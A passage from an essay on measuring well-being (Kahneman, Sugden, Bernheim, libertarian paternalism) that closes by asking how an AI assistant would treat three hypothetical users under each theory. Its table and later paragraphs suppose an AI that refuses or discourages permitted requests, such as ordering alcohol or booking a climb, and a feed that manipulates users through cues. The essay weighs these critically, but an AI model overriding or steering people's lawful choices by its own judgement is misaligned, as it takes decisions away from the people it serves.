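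The last two cases also suggest a test: whether a person would make the same choice after seeing an accurate record of how they felt. Clara's wish to climb again and Leo's wish to repeat the longer trial both come from memory, so "I would do it again" is weak evidence of what either wants. Leo only wanted less pain, so the record would give him a reason to switch. Clara wanted to reach the summit, and a record of ten bad days wouldn't show that she had failed. If it did change her mind, that would suggest that she had also been choosing by a flattering memory.

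Sugden mainly objects that this approach assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent reasoner inside each person whose preferences would appear if the mistakes were removed. He sees no psychological evidence for one. What people think matters in life may shift with the situation as easily as what they want for lunch. Clara may endorse climbing when asked in January, but sincerely endorse never leaving home again when asked in a storm at 7,000 metres.

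Two critics try to avoid assuming that people have an inner rational agent. The philosopher Johanna Thoma proposes starting from what a person cares about now and asking what good, well-informed reasoning would conclude from it. Sugden answers that those concerns may be unstable. The economist Douglas Bernheim would overrule a choice only if the person had misunderstood the options. Suppose Norma chooses a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. On Bernheim's view, the red box is better for her if she would have chosen it after looking inside both. Sugden agrees that correcting this sort of mistake may be unobjectionable.

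Sugden disagrees about a harder case. In an experiment by Bernheim and two colleagues, people valued an investment differently depending on whether they saw its final payout or its rate of compound interest. For people who misunderstood compound interest, the researchers treated the valuation given after seeing the payout as correct. Sugden replies that the two descriptions of the investment are equally accurate, so there is no reason to call one valuation right and the other wrong.

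Leo's mistake is closer to Norma's than to the investor's. The pain record describes the trials better than his memory does, because his memory left out how long they lasted. Once he sees the record, he can correct himself without anyone telling him what to care about. The answer is weakest when a person's considered views change and no missing fact explains why. Some drinkers want to quit every morning but not at night, and are sincere both times. Trusting the morning view because no bottle is in sight requires a judgement about which conditions are good for thinking, and the drinker might not share that judgement at night.

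### Several things at once

Kahneman eventually rejected any single measure. In an interview for Sam Harris' *Thinking about Thinking*, he argues that a definition of well-being can't ignore people's goals, since people seem to care more about achieving them than about experienced happiness. But he thinks it would also be wrong to look only at satisfaction, because two people who are equally satisfied with their lives may have very different everyday feelings.

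On a plural view, different things can matter in different cases. Only Leo's comfort was at stake, so his experience should decide. For Clara, achievement matters as well as comfort, and for Tom, his health and his resolution to stay sober also matter. The view fits all three cases well, but partly because it is so flexible. Unless it has a rule for weighing these things, someone who wanted to stop Clara could give her suffering more weight.

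Benjamin and his colleagues try to get the weights from people themselves. They listed 136 aspects of life and asked people to choose between small improvements in pairs of them, such as slightly more love or slightly more control over their lives. People cared a lot about health but not about longevity, and they also cared about living morally. Feeling happy didn't rank especially high. The team wants to use answers like these to build an index of national well-being.

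This makes the weights less arbitrary, but it brings back the problem of which judgements to trust, since the answers are hypothetical choices made on reflection. The questions are also ambiguous. UCLA Anderson Review reports that many people take family and friends into account when asked about their own well-being, however the researchers word the question. Some of the agreement between happiness and choice in the surveys may therefore come from people who count their children's happiness as their own. Average weights also wouldn't settle what to do about Clara, who cares more about mountains than most people do.

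### What an AI would do

Suppose Tom, Leo and Clara each have an AI assistant. Tom asks it to order vodka, Leo asks for the longer trial and Clara asks it to book another climb. What it should do depends on which answer its designers accept:

| The AI goes by | Tom | Leo | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Restrains him, if it expects drinking to make him feel worse overall | Gives him the shorter trial | Discourages her, unless later pride would outweigh the misery |
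| Choice | Orders the vodka | Gives him the longer trial | Books the climb |
| Reflection | Waits, then asks again when the craving has passed | Shows him both records and asks again | Books the climb |
| Several things | Asks what matters to him tonight and suggests waiting | Shows him both records and asks again | Asks whether anything has changed, then books the climb |

Waiting works best when a passing cue is the problem. A short delay might be enough for Tom, although he may soon meet another cue. Waiting won't help Leo, because his memory will be just as misleading tomorrow. He needs information instead. Asking usually takes little effort, but an assistant that questioned every purchase would be very annoying, and a craving can also affect the answer.

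Each of these policies except following people's choices can be accused of paternalism. Sugden defines paternalism as acting as if another adult were a child and you were their guardian, typically without being invited to. He cites John Stuart Mill's principle that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to use power over them against their will. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend a gentler form, "libertarian paternalism", which steers people towards better choices but leaves them free to choose otherwise. In Time's *10 Questions for Daniel Kahneman*, Kahneman gives the example of employers enrolling workers in a savings plan automatically and letting them opt out.

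The charge of paternalism is most serious against an AI that goes by enjoyment, because it could overrule both what Clara chooses and what she thinks on reflection. Kahneman and colleagues say they are not arguing for paternalism. They reject only one common argument against it, that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them, and think there are better ones, such as the value of freedom and the danger that those with the power to coerce will abuse it. Both apply to an AI that controls what millions of people can buy or watch. A hedonist could accept these arguments and have the AI tell Clara how she is likely to feel, then leave the decision to her.

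An AI has a good defence for acting on what a person wants on reflection if the person has asked it to. If Tom told it last week to block orders for alcohol, blocking one carries out his own instruction. The defence is much weaker if the AI only guesses that he would want the block. Even if he did ask for it, Tom may beg the AI to lift the block tonight. Agreeing in advance how he can cancel it, perhaps with a day's notice, would respect both requests better than leaving the AI to decide which one reflects what he really wants.

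Some people argue that paternalism is unavoidable because, if preferences are inconsistent, someone has to decide which ones to satisfy. Sugden (2008), in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, replies that markets work by mutual advantage and don't need anyone to make that decision. A shopkeeper sells Tom what he asks for without having to know whether he will regret it.

This defence works better for an AI that only carries out requests than for one that also decides what people see. Thaler and Sunstein describe a stand at Chicago's O'Hare Airport that sells cinnamon buns and spreads their smell across the walkway, tempting travellers on their way to buy fruit and yoghurt. Sugden thinks this is objectionable only if the travellers' plan to eat fruit is what they truly want. But a feed that learns which cues work on each user can tempt them and then treat the resulting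 clicks as requests. Its designers can't say they are merely respecting users' choices, because they helped shape those choices.

A plural view risks letting designers hide their own values in the weights they set. An AI that gave health a high weight might nag Clara about frostbite for years. Letting her change the weights would help. So would telling her which consideration led to each suggestion, so that she could object to the reason as well as the advice.
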